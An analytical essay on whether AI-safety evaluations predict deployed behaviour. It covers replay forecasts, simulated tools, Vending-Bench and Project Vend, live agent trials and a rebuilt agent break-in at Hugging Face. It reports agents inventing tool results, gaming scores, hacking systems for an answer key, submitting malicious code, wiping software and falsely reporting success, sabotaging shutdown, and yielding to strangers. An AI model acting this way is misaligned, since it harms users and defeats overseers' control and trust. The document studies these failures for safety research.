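| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

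Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as its predecessor, an increase nobody could have predicted from the predecessor's rate alone. It also predicted that made-up facts would become much rarer, but they became more common.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a fall, but the rate more than tripled. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by auditing replays of that model. Replay can therefore help discover a behaviour even when it gives a very inaccurate forecast of how common that behaviour will be.

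Williams and colleagues traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. Any gap between the rate in these replays and the real rate must come from the replay environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. The gap between the rate in these replays and the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the live service's software, which it has since corrected. That is plausible, but only another forecast checked after a release can show how much the correction helped.

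### Replaying a coding agent's work

Coding agents are harder to replay, because one answer can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems could cause the damage the replay is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools.

They tried this on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The new model was GPT-5.5. A judging model saw the real and simulated continuations of a task in random order and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases.

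The researchers then let the simulator read the record of the original run, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool calls and their results, and consult network services without changing them. With all four abilities, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell it from the real one.

The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still notice differences. A simulated result can also be believable but wrong. If the simulator reports that a file is missing when the real system would have opened it, the agent may spend the rest of the task on a problem that never existed. Williams and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 repeat its own Codex tasks, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is encouraging, but forecasting a new model's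 behaviour is harder, because when a new model takes a different route through a task, the simulator can copy less from the record of the original run.

### What old conversations cannot cover

In ordinary chat, each replay covers only the next answer, so a problem that builds up over several exchanges will go unnoticed unless it appears in that answer. In the team's preliminary trials, however, replaying more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

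Rare failures are a more serious gap. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million replays:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

If a service handled a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times daily. Researchers still need tests that deliberately create dangerous situations.

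Old conversations also reflect what people asked of the old model. If a new model is the first that can run a company's payroll unaided, users will start asking it to, but no replay will include such a request. A forecast is therefore least reliable when a new model has large new abilities, which is also when people may be most worried about it.

A replay is also odd because a different model wrote the earlier answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice this. They inserted text into a model's side of a conversation that contradicted its usual preferences, such as favouring blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never disowned text it had written. It also often returned to its usual preference without saying that anything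 was wrong. Models almost never mentioned the insertions unprompted.

This probably had little effect on OpenAI's chat forecasts. The results when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations differed from those when it continued its own by at most about 2.5-fold, and that difference includes any such effect. A model from another company might react more strongly to the unfamiliar style.

Outsiders can't obtain recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Predictions from WildChat were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases,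 compared with 50% for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for such old data, but it doesn't extend to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, than for the other behaviours. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and about two thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages. So the public substitute is weakest for the agents that these forecasts most need to cover.

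### Results from outside OpenAI

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with coding agents. The team, which included staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had a language model simulate everything that followed, including the tool results. They then showed the tested model the simulated session and the original and asked which looked more like real use. With the best single technique for improving realism, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each chose the simulation less than 20% of the time.

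Their simulator started from only the first message, whereas OpenAI's had the original run and a copy of the code, which may explain much of the gap between their result and OpenAI's 49.5%. Souly and colleagues had also come close to parity without OpenAI's records, but they tested older models, and newer ones may require more realism. This outside work tested how convincing re-created tasks are. None of it forecast rates and checked them after a release, so the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts has not been replicated.

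Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that realism changes which kinds of misbehaviour appear. They took 149 invented scenarios and had a language model draft and revise each step of the simulation until it looked more like real use. In the original versions, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. In the more realistic versions, it raised its concerns within the company, and its overall score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6 had usually refused harmful requests when the harm was obvious, but it more often went along with them when they were hidden in routine work, so its score rose.

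More realistic tests produced less misconduct from GPT-5.5, the opposite of what the blackmail figures would suggest. Measured sabotage also fell to almost zero in Gram, a study of Google's Gemini agents that Ahlqvist and colleagues describe, when the scenes were more realistic and contained fewer nudges towards misbehaviour. That fall may owe more to the reduction in nudges than to the realism. Either way, researchers can't correct an unrealistic test by assuming that the true rate must be higher.

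OpenAI has continued to use replays for newer models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could reflect better conduct, or Astra may have recognised the simulation more often. In the 100 cybersecurity challenges at the UK AI Security Institute, Astra's reasoning in 89% of runs stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. OpenAI's simulated tools may be much more convincing than the institute's, so interpreting the drop requires knowing how often Astra's reasoning also questioned the tools in OpenAI's replays. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

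### From rates to goals

A replay can estimate how often an agent does something in situations that already occur, but not what goal the agent is pursuing. Testing the mouse only with the cheese in its usual corner has the same limit, because the mouse would go there whether it was pursuing the cheese or the corner.

Sheahan and Carroll describe calculator hacking as a behavior GPT-5.1 learned, in which it superficially calls the search tool in order to calculate. The model may have learned to pursue the appearance of having searched, or the search tool may have been a convenient way to do arithmetic. A replay would produce the same count of calculator hacking in either case. Researchers could tell the two apart by replaying the same conversations with an ordinary calculator added to the tools. If the model used the search tool only for arithmetic, it would probably switch to the calculator.

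Real records sometimes contain a few situations that separate two goals. In the invented company where 1% of repair jobs included a faulty test, 10,000 replays chosen at random would include about 100 jobs in which passing the tests conflicts with repairing the program. The company could find those jobs and replay each one several times to see which goal the agent pursues when the two conflict. It would have to reweight the result before using it as a rate for all its jobs.

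Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited a real task before replaying it. A long-running agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test.

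With about four added pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook a person for a simulation. If that were the reason, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding justifications for whatever let it continue with its task. The explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts about who would suffer, which fits an agent that pursues its task within the limits it is clearly told to observe.

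The evidence isn't conclusive. The edited summary contradicted itself, which the model noticed in at least one run, and the model may have doubted the added facts while acting but accepted them when questioned. All the runs also start from the same incident, at a point where the model had already prepared its attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often suspected it was in a simulation.

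Even if Mythos 5 was pursuing its task, it could have used the attack as just one of several ways to finish, or it could have preferred the attack to a safer method. Another replay could offer a legitimate solution that takes no more effort than the attack. If Mythos 5 chose that solution, that would suggest the attack was only a means to finish the task.

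## Compare the prediction with live trials and incidents

A replay can forecast what an agent will do, but the agent works with simulated tools and nobody acts on its answers. To check a forecast fully, researchers have to watch the agent deal with real people and systems. Economists move toward such trials in steps, so that when a laboratory result fails, they can see which step caused the failure.

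### From the laboratory to the market floor

*Field experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) lists six factors that determine how close an experiment is to the field, including the participants, the task and the stakes, and sorts experiments into four types. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) distinguishes these types by who takes part, the setting, and whether participants know they are in a study.

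A laboratory experiment usually puts students in an invented setting. An artefactual field experiment keeps the invented setting but recruits people from the market of interest, such as professional bidders. In a framed field experiment, those people do a real task for real stakes and know they are in a study. In a natural field experiment, they do what they normally do without knowing they are in a study.

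| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Aware of the study | Rough equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Students | Invented | Yes | A small research model in a grid |
| Artefactual field | People from the market | Invented | Yes | The deployed model in a simulated office |
| Framed field | People from the market | Real | Yes | The deployed model in a contained live system |
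| Natural field | People from the market | Real | No | The deployed model in ordinary use |

The equivalence is weakest for awareness of being tested. An economist can keep people unaware of an experiment by not telling them about it, but an agent may suspect a test in ordinary use and fail to recognize one in a simulation. Researchers therefore have to measure an agent's awareness at every step.

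List writes the gap between a laboratory effect and the effect in the field as

τ_lab − τ_field = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

τ is the average effect of whatever the experimenter changes. The four terms on the right are the parts of the gap that come from the participants (Δ_S), the environment (Δ_E), awareness (Δ_A), and people's choice to take part (Δ_P). Moving down the table removes Δ_S, then Δ_E, then Δ_A and Δ_P together. Agents don't volunteer, so Δ_P is zero for them.

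List (2005), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, took the sports-card dealers discussed earlier through a sequence like this. Dealers and customers first played an abstract game in a room beside a card show. A buyer sent between $5 and $80, and the seller chose a quality level. Better quality cost the seller more, so a purely selfish seller would always choose the lowest, but the dealers gave better quality for higher prices, as students had in earlier studies. List then used payoffs based on real card prices, had people play once instead of five times, and added the language of card trading. In the last laboratory version, people traded cash for goods face to face.

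The dealers remained generous through all of these changes. They mostly stopped being generous on the market floor, where buyers offered $20 or $65 for a card and the dealers didn't know about the experiment. There, quality rose with price only among local dealers. The abstract setting is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and a better one is that dealers in the other versions were being watched or had agreed to take part. Camerer's reanalysis makes the size of the drop less certain, but the intermediate versions were needed to find where it occurred.

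The method works only if researchers make the same change at every step. In a hypothetical study, they add a deadline to half of an agent's tasks and count how often it takes a shortcut, using 500 tasks for each figure.

| Step | No deadline | Deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10% | 24% | +14 points |
| Simulated office | 6% | 18% | +12 points |
| Contained live system | 5% | 16% | +11 points |
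| Ordinary use | 4% | 5% | +1 point |

The effect falls by 10 points at the last step, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two-point fall from the grid to the office could easily be due to chance. The larger fall may have occurred because the agent recognised the contained system as a test, or because real users check its work more closely. Adding similar checks to the contained system would test the second explanation.

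The last step raises an ethical problem because a company that adds deadlines to see whether its agent cheats is also experimenting on the users who need the work. The trial also covers only one setting, so its result may not hold in others. In List's example, a retailer that runs a natural field experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026 still has to argue that the result holds for Phoenix in 2030. For agents, switching to the next model may be as big a change as moving from Atlanta to Phoenix.

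### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Running a vending business has been tested in a nearly matched simulation and live trial. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent found suppliers, ordered stock by email and set prices, for up to 2,000 messages. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model had five runs, and its score was the value of its cash and stock at the end.

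Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but that total rose in only three of its five runs. In the shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. It then tried to contact the FBI when the $2 charges continued.

Nobody seems to have registered a forecast for a real shop. Someone reading these results would probably have expected a newer Claude model to make money more often than not and to lose track of events occasionally.

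Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked it and posed as the wholesaler. The agent chose the goods, set the prices and used Slack to talk to customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic staff.

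The shop lost money. Some of the trouble resembled the simulation's bad runs. For example, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and later claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. But customers also talked it into discounts, and it gave away items including a tungsten cube and sold other metal cubes at a loss. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then resumed within days.

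Vending-Bench could not have revealed the haggling because it simulated customers with a formula, which calculated daily sales from prices, weather, day of the week and variety of goods. A high price reduced sales, but customers could not ask for a discount.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the model had learned to please the person it was talking to as a proxy for being useful. The agent also lost some of the money through simple error, because it quoted prices without checking what the goods would cost.

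The follow-up helps a little to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models, which could always see what they had paid for their stock and had to check prices before quoting them. Losing weeks became rare, which suggests that mistakes had caused much of the damage. The models were still eager to please. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways, but that agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled.

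Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and its staff also grew tired of asking for deals. A cleaner test would change only how an unprofitable discount is presented, once as a customer's request and once as an option in the pricing software, with the cost visible to the agent both times. If the agent granted the discount only to the customer, it would probably be pursuing approval. If it chose the discount both times, it would more likely be bad at pricing.

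Later models have shown almost the opposite fault in simulation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than its rivals, but also that it avoided refunds and coordinated prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 price truces, compared with two for a GPT model.

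The agents that were ruthless in simulation and the ones that were soft with real customers ran on different models with different set-ups, so the setting alone may not explain the difference between them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes Petersson as saying that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation". To measure how much the setting contributed, someone would have to run the office shop with Opus 5 under its simulation instructions.

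The live trials have at least improved the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a new version that draws on real deployments and adds hostile suppliers and delays. Andon Labs now has more deployments to learn from. It had installed seven real machines by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and Fortune (2026) reports that an agent running its San Francisco store has hired two full-time workers. The store is still partly contained, because Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* describes turning the histories of such businesses into repeatable tests. These could test each new model on situations that had already caused trouble, but customers in a recorded history can't respond to a new agent's offers.

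### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a live trial with far fewer limits on what the agents could do. Six agents worked around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with email, a chat server and persistent memory. They could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

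Nobody ran a matching simulation first, so there is no prediction to check. But many of the failures could not have happened in a maze or a single-user test, because they arose when someone other than the agent's owner asked for something. Agents carried out most of these requests, and one gave an outsider a list of 124 emails.

In another case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting its whole email account. After the researcher approved this twice, the agent wiped its local email software, which the owner then had to reinstall. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's site.

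Persistence in an assigned task could explain why the agent kept looking for another method, and error explains the false report. Neither explains why it put a stranger's request ahead of its owner's interests, but a learned tendency to satisfy whoever is speaking would. Researchers could repeat the case with a working delete tool. If the agent then deleted only one email, the reset was just a means of carrying out the request.

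A second case bears on whose wishes the agent follows. The agent had named researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them used its apology to press for larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the chat server. When its owner told it that it could stay, it stayed. It may have been deferring to its owner or agreeing with whoever spoke last. If the researcher had repeated the demand after the owner spoke, the agent's response would have helped show which.

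The longest-running failures probably weren't cases of extreme persistence. When a researcher asked an agent to watch a file, it started two programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages, but not when to stop, continued for at least nine days. In an earlier attempt, an agent told to check for changes until there were none finished in about three minutes. The agents also rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue long tasks on their own and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead, though faulty scheduling software may partly explain this. Misjudging what the request required explains the endless programs better than a general drive to continue does.

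Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They also report attempts that failed, including one in which the agent refused to help fake an email's sender. Twenty experts were looking for weaknesses, so neither the successes nor the refusals show what an ordinary owner would see in two weeks.

### The Hugging Face incident, rebuilt

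Sometimes researchers build the experiment after the live event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained the answer key to a test. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident in small artificial environments with publicly available models.

Slocum and colleagues divide what the agents did into four behaviours. Agents working on tasks they could not complete as set wrote files to storage they shared with other agents. Some asked the other agents for help, some posted solutions and security weaknesses, and some used what they found in the shared storage to reach outside systems. The researchers built an environment for each behaviour and ran models 64 times in each.

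Existing tests would mostly have missed this. According to Slocum and colleagues, standard alignment tests don't measure most of the four behaviours and look for one kind of misconduct in one run. The real incident built up over many thousands of runs. A behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 6% chance of appearing in a batch of 64 runs and an over 99% chance of appearing in 5,000. With shared storage, a single message may be enough, because every other agent can read it.

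Asking other agents for help was the hardest behaviour to reproduce. It became much more common when the researchers added a line stating that the model had been trained to collaborate, which may be true of OpenAI's model. The researchers also didn't know what messages the real agents had seen, so the rebuilt environment is probably least faithful at this step.

Given enough computing power, a language model acting as an automated auditor produced all four behaviours from general descriptions. This is useful for checking new models, but someone still has to supply the descriptions, and here the researchers wrote them after the incident. Similarly, economists studying Dutch auctions added a slow clock to their laboratory experiments after field results had disagreed with the earlier laboratory results.

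It is harder to tell what the agents were pursuing. Over-persistence fits much of the behaviour, since the agents kept looking for ways to finish tasks they could not complete. One model, GLM 5.2, expressed reservations about hacking in only 2 of 64 runs of the first environment, and proceeded both times. But it voiced concern about making up the missing data in 47 of the 64 runs, so it was evidently not indifferent to every rule.

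The agents may also have misunderstood what was allowed. When the researchers later asked agents to reflect, the agents acknowledged that they had cheated. This is some evidence against a misunderstanding, but an agent may recognise cheating when asked about it without having seen it as cheating while working.

The real agents kept probing Hugging Face after they had the answer key, which persistence in the task doesn't explain. Slocum and colleagues cite a METR investigation, which suggests the agents may have been learning how the scoring worked in order to score higher. A high score would then be a proxy goal learned in training. METR also suggests a learned tendency to explore whatever is available or to serve the group. In the rebuilt environments, some agents found the scoring code and changed their behaviour to suit it, which fits the first explanation.

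Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents the answer key at the start and fully explaining the scoring in half the runs. Agents that were only persisting in the task should submit the answer and stop. Agents pursuing a higher score should keep probing without the explanation and mostly stop with it. If agents kept probing in both conditions, a habit of exploration would be more likely. Researchers could then run each agent alone to see whether the group mattered.

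The rebuilt agents often suspected that their task was artificial, and so did the real agents, which recognised a well-known public test. Slocum and colleagues doubt that this suspicion is the main reason for the hacking. Even so, the incident is a poor guide to how the same agents would treat a customer's spreadsheet, because it happened in a contained system whose containment failed, which is close to ordinary use but not the same.

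### Nineteen cases out of an unknown number

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Each well-documented case can establish that a kind of failure happens outside a planned test. The total cannot establish how often, because it depends on much more than the agents' conduct:

published cases = N × p × d × r

N is the number of tasks the agents carried out, p is the chance of an incident in each task, d is the chance that somebody detects an incident, and r is the chance that the company publishes a detected incident.

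Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents carried out 100 million tasks. If the company detected and published every incident, 19 cases would mean one incident in about 5.3 million tasks. If it detected a tenth of the incidents and published a fifth of those, the same 19 cases would mean 950 incidents, or one in about 105,000 tasks. A company that publishes no cases may therefore have well-behaved agents or may not be looking for incidents, and better monitoring can make a company's record appear to get worse.

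The incident list is also a biased sample of failures. A break-in at another company attracts attention, but a coding agent that makes the tests pass without fixing the program may satisfy the user and go unreported, even though its failure is much more like that of the mouse that ran to the corner. Incident lists therefore probably underrepresent agents that quietly pursue a proxy, compared with agents that conspicuously persist too far.

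A company could estimate the missing rate by checking ordinary tasks at random, whether or not anyone had complained. If careful reviewers examined 3,000 of them and found no agent pursuing a proxy, the true rate for that kind of work would very likely be below one in 1,000.

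## Grade a claim of transfer, with a worked case

Someone grading a claim of transfer rarely has 3,000 reviewed tasks to go on and usually has to judge from a few artificial experiments. The review of 19 studies by Uuk and colleagues is a good place to start because it explains exactly how they reached the verdict "weakly plausible" from such experiments.

### From scores to a verdict

Three of the researchers independently rated each study's construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers all the important aspects of a property) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". When they disagreed, they used the majority rating. They then used a fixed rule to turn the three ratings into a grade.

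| Scores | Evidence for the property | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient", mostly "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| No "insufficient", at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

Finally, they combined the grades for each of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and goal misgeneralization. Some studies were relevant to several properties, so there were 25 assessments. On external validity, 24 were rated "caution" and one was rated "insufficient".

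The rule gives all three kinds of validity equal weight, which makes it too lenient for a claim of transfer. One study of whether models understand their own situation received "highly implausible", the strongest grade against the property, even though it scored only a "caution" on external validity. For claims of transfer, the external validity score should limit the overall grade, so that a "caution" rules out both "highly" grades.

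The grades also depend on who does the scoring. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, but 79% of their individual ratings were "caution", so some of that agreement may only reflect a habit of choosing the middle rating. The team estimates that stricter raters would move five of the eight properties, including goal misgeneralization, from "weakly plausible" to "speculative".

The grade for goal misgeneralization is based on a single study, which isn't one of the maze experiments. Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Uuk and colleagues doubted that this was goal misgeneralization, because the answers might have been random or inconsistent.

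Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They trained a small model on harmless statements of unpopular taste in art, music and architecture. Afterwards, 5.9% of its coherent answers to standard questions counted as misaligned, compared with about 4% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on anything unusual rather than from a new goal. The measured rate also varied with the grading method, ranging from 3.7% to 12.9% when they regraded the same answers with a different judging model or a slightly different cut-off.

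All the systems in the 19 studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict applies to models that Uuk and colleagues describe as one generation behind the leading ones. Newer studies could update it, except perhaps for the most dangerous behaviours, which may be irresponsible to test realistically. For example, a realistic test of whether a model would copy itself to outside servers has to give it a real chance to do so.

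### What would have happened anyway

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but mostly repeated a request for an orange.

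Terrace had considered a simpler explanation, that the apes kept signing until a treat arrived. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming too often lacks a stated alternative like this and a control condition that could reveal it. They say they want better methods because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

Gupta and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which some models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down. Other researchers then found that much of this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

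To prevent such misreadings, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to declare which kind of evidence they have:

- Behavioural evidence establishes how often a model does something in a stated setting.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour consistently has effects that matter for safety in a plausible deployment.
- Causal evidence establishes why the behaviour happens, which requires changing the supposed cause and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted.

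A study can identify a cause without showing any harm, so these kinds of evidence are not successive levels. But people often read behavioural evidence as if it were causal, for instance when they turn a count of how often a model lies into a claim about its goals.

Their checklist starts before the experiment, when researchers define the behaviour in measurable terms, state what doesn't count, and write down two to five other explanations. They include control cases that look similar but shouldn't trigger the behaviour, vary the wording of prompts, and compare automated graders with human ones. At the end, they report which of the other explanations remain plausible.

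A demonstration that something can happen is valuable even before anyone has done all this. Controls matter much more for a claim that something tends to happen, because researchers can produce almost any tendency by asking for it. Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence have delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that behavioural evidence already justifies monitoring and further study, and that people may act on weak evidence as long as they do not describe it as strong. That seems right, so a grade should influence how people word a claim more than whether they investigate it.

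### From a key in a grid to a file in a repository

The claim in this worked case is that familiar but irrelevant objects will distract coding agents in their work, since a language model drifts towards a useless key in a grid. Arghal and colleagues, who ran the grid experiment, don't make this claim, though a reader could easily infer it from their result. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and they leave other models and more complex settings to future work.

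The sentence combines three claims that need separate grades: that the model drifts towards the key, that an association from its training causes the drift, and that something similar will happen to coding agents.

In the grid with two equally short routes, the key pickup rate was 67.3%. The published results omit how often the model took the same route when there was no key, and a judge needs that figure to grade the drift. Without it, 50% is only a guess at the baseline.

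| Share taking that route without the key | Apparent effect of the key |
|---|---|
| 50% | +17 points |
| 60% | +7 points |
| 67% | None |
| 75% | −8 points |

The number of runs limits how small an effect the comparison could detect. The paper describes 100 pairs of runs, but if its percentages are simple shares, they are possible only with 98 or 49 pairs. With 98 pairs, the share without the key would have to be below about 54% for the key's effect to be statistically clear. Arghal and colleagues attribute a drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% to the key, but that would be a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance.

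Two of their other measures need a similar baseline. The squares the model visited with and without the key overlapped by 66% on average, which they take as a sign that the key changed its behaviour. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs without a key would also differ. In the grid where 75% of wrong moves went towards a useless key, some wrong moves would have gone towards that square even if it had been empty.

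The judge should also ask how many distinct grids there were, since repeated runs in one layout are no evidence about others. The paper doesn't give the number. The experiments used only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on its low reasoning setting.

The prompt is the most serious alternative explanation to the learned association. It explained keys, required the model to fetch one before opening a door, and included an example grid with a key and a door. Before every move, it also included whether the model was carrying a key. All this could have sent the model towards the key even if it had learned nothing about keys in training.

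We can't tell from the detour alone whether the association or the prompt caused it, because both explanations predict it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, so its outcome is no evidence of whether a model is safe.

Transfer to coding agents is also doubtful. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a working agent differs from a model answering a short questionnaire in its inputs, outputs, interactions with its surroundings, and internal processing. The grid is closer to real work than a questionnaire, since the model moves and sees the result. But the model's input is a small map with a legend for every symbol, while a coding agent has to work out what matters from files, messages and error reports.

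The model in the grid could also see that there was no door and that the key was therefore useless. A coding agent often has to open a file to tell whether it is relevant. Opening an irrelevant file may therefore be sensible exploration, so the same outward behaviour would not mean the same thing in the two cases.

Under Uuk and colleagues' rule, reasonable grades would be:

| Claim | Construct | Content | External | Grade |
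|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B drifts towards a useless key in these grids | Caution | Caution | Reasonable | Weakly plausible |
| An association from training causes the drift | Insufficient | Caution | Reasonable | Speculative |
| Familiar but irrelevant objects will distract coding agents | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Speculative |

The claims about the drift and its cause score "reasonable" on external validity only because they are limited to the model and grids in the experiment. The claim about coding agents fails on setting, and also on content because a key is only one familiar object.

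Uuk and colleagues point out that the label "speculative" can hide the difference between a positive result from an artificial setting and no result at all. A verdict should therefore include a sentence stating what the researchers observed. The strongest such sentence the evidence allows is probably this: "When the instructions explained keys, GPT-OSS-20B picked up an unneeded key in 17% of runs in one kind of text grid and 67% in another, which is a reason to test whether irrelevant files distract coding agents."

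The sentence states only how often the model picked up the key. It doesn't claim that the key attracted the model, because the control share is missing and could also be 67%. It mentions the instructions so that readers can see the rival explanation, and it mentions coding agents only as something to test.

### Designing the next study

The easiest next step is to repeat the grid experiment with at least 50 distinct grids and several models. Researchers could publish the share of runs that take each route without the key, and replace the key with a meaningless symbol in some runs. They could also remove all mention of keys from the prompt. If the detour then disappeared, that would remove the main reason to expect it in coding agents.

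If the detour survived, the researchers could move to real code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) provides a template. The study took its tasks from merged pull requests, which are changes a project has already accepted. The agent received a description of the change and the code from before it was made. The project's own tests, which the agent never saw, then checked its work. The study also deleted the later history so that the agent couldn't look up the answer. Each of two agents ran each task three times under every condition, so conditions could be compared within the same task.

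The new study could apply this method to 50 repositories. Some tasks should replay jobs that users gave to a coding agent, since descriptions of accepted changes may be tidier than ordinary requests. In most versions of each task, the researchers would add a short script that lists the installed software but isn't used by the project. They would name it either "fix_helper", which sounds useful for a repair, or "list_versions", which doesn't. Some prompts would contain a line explaining that repairs can require helper scripts, to imitate the grid's instructions about keys.

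| Version | Planted script | Line about helper scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No |
| 2 | list_versions | No |
| 3 | fix_helper | No |
| 4 | list_versions | Yes |
| 5 | fix_helper | Yes |

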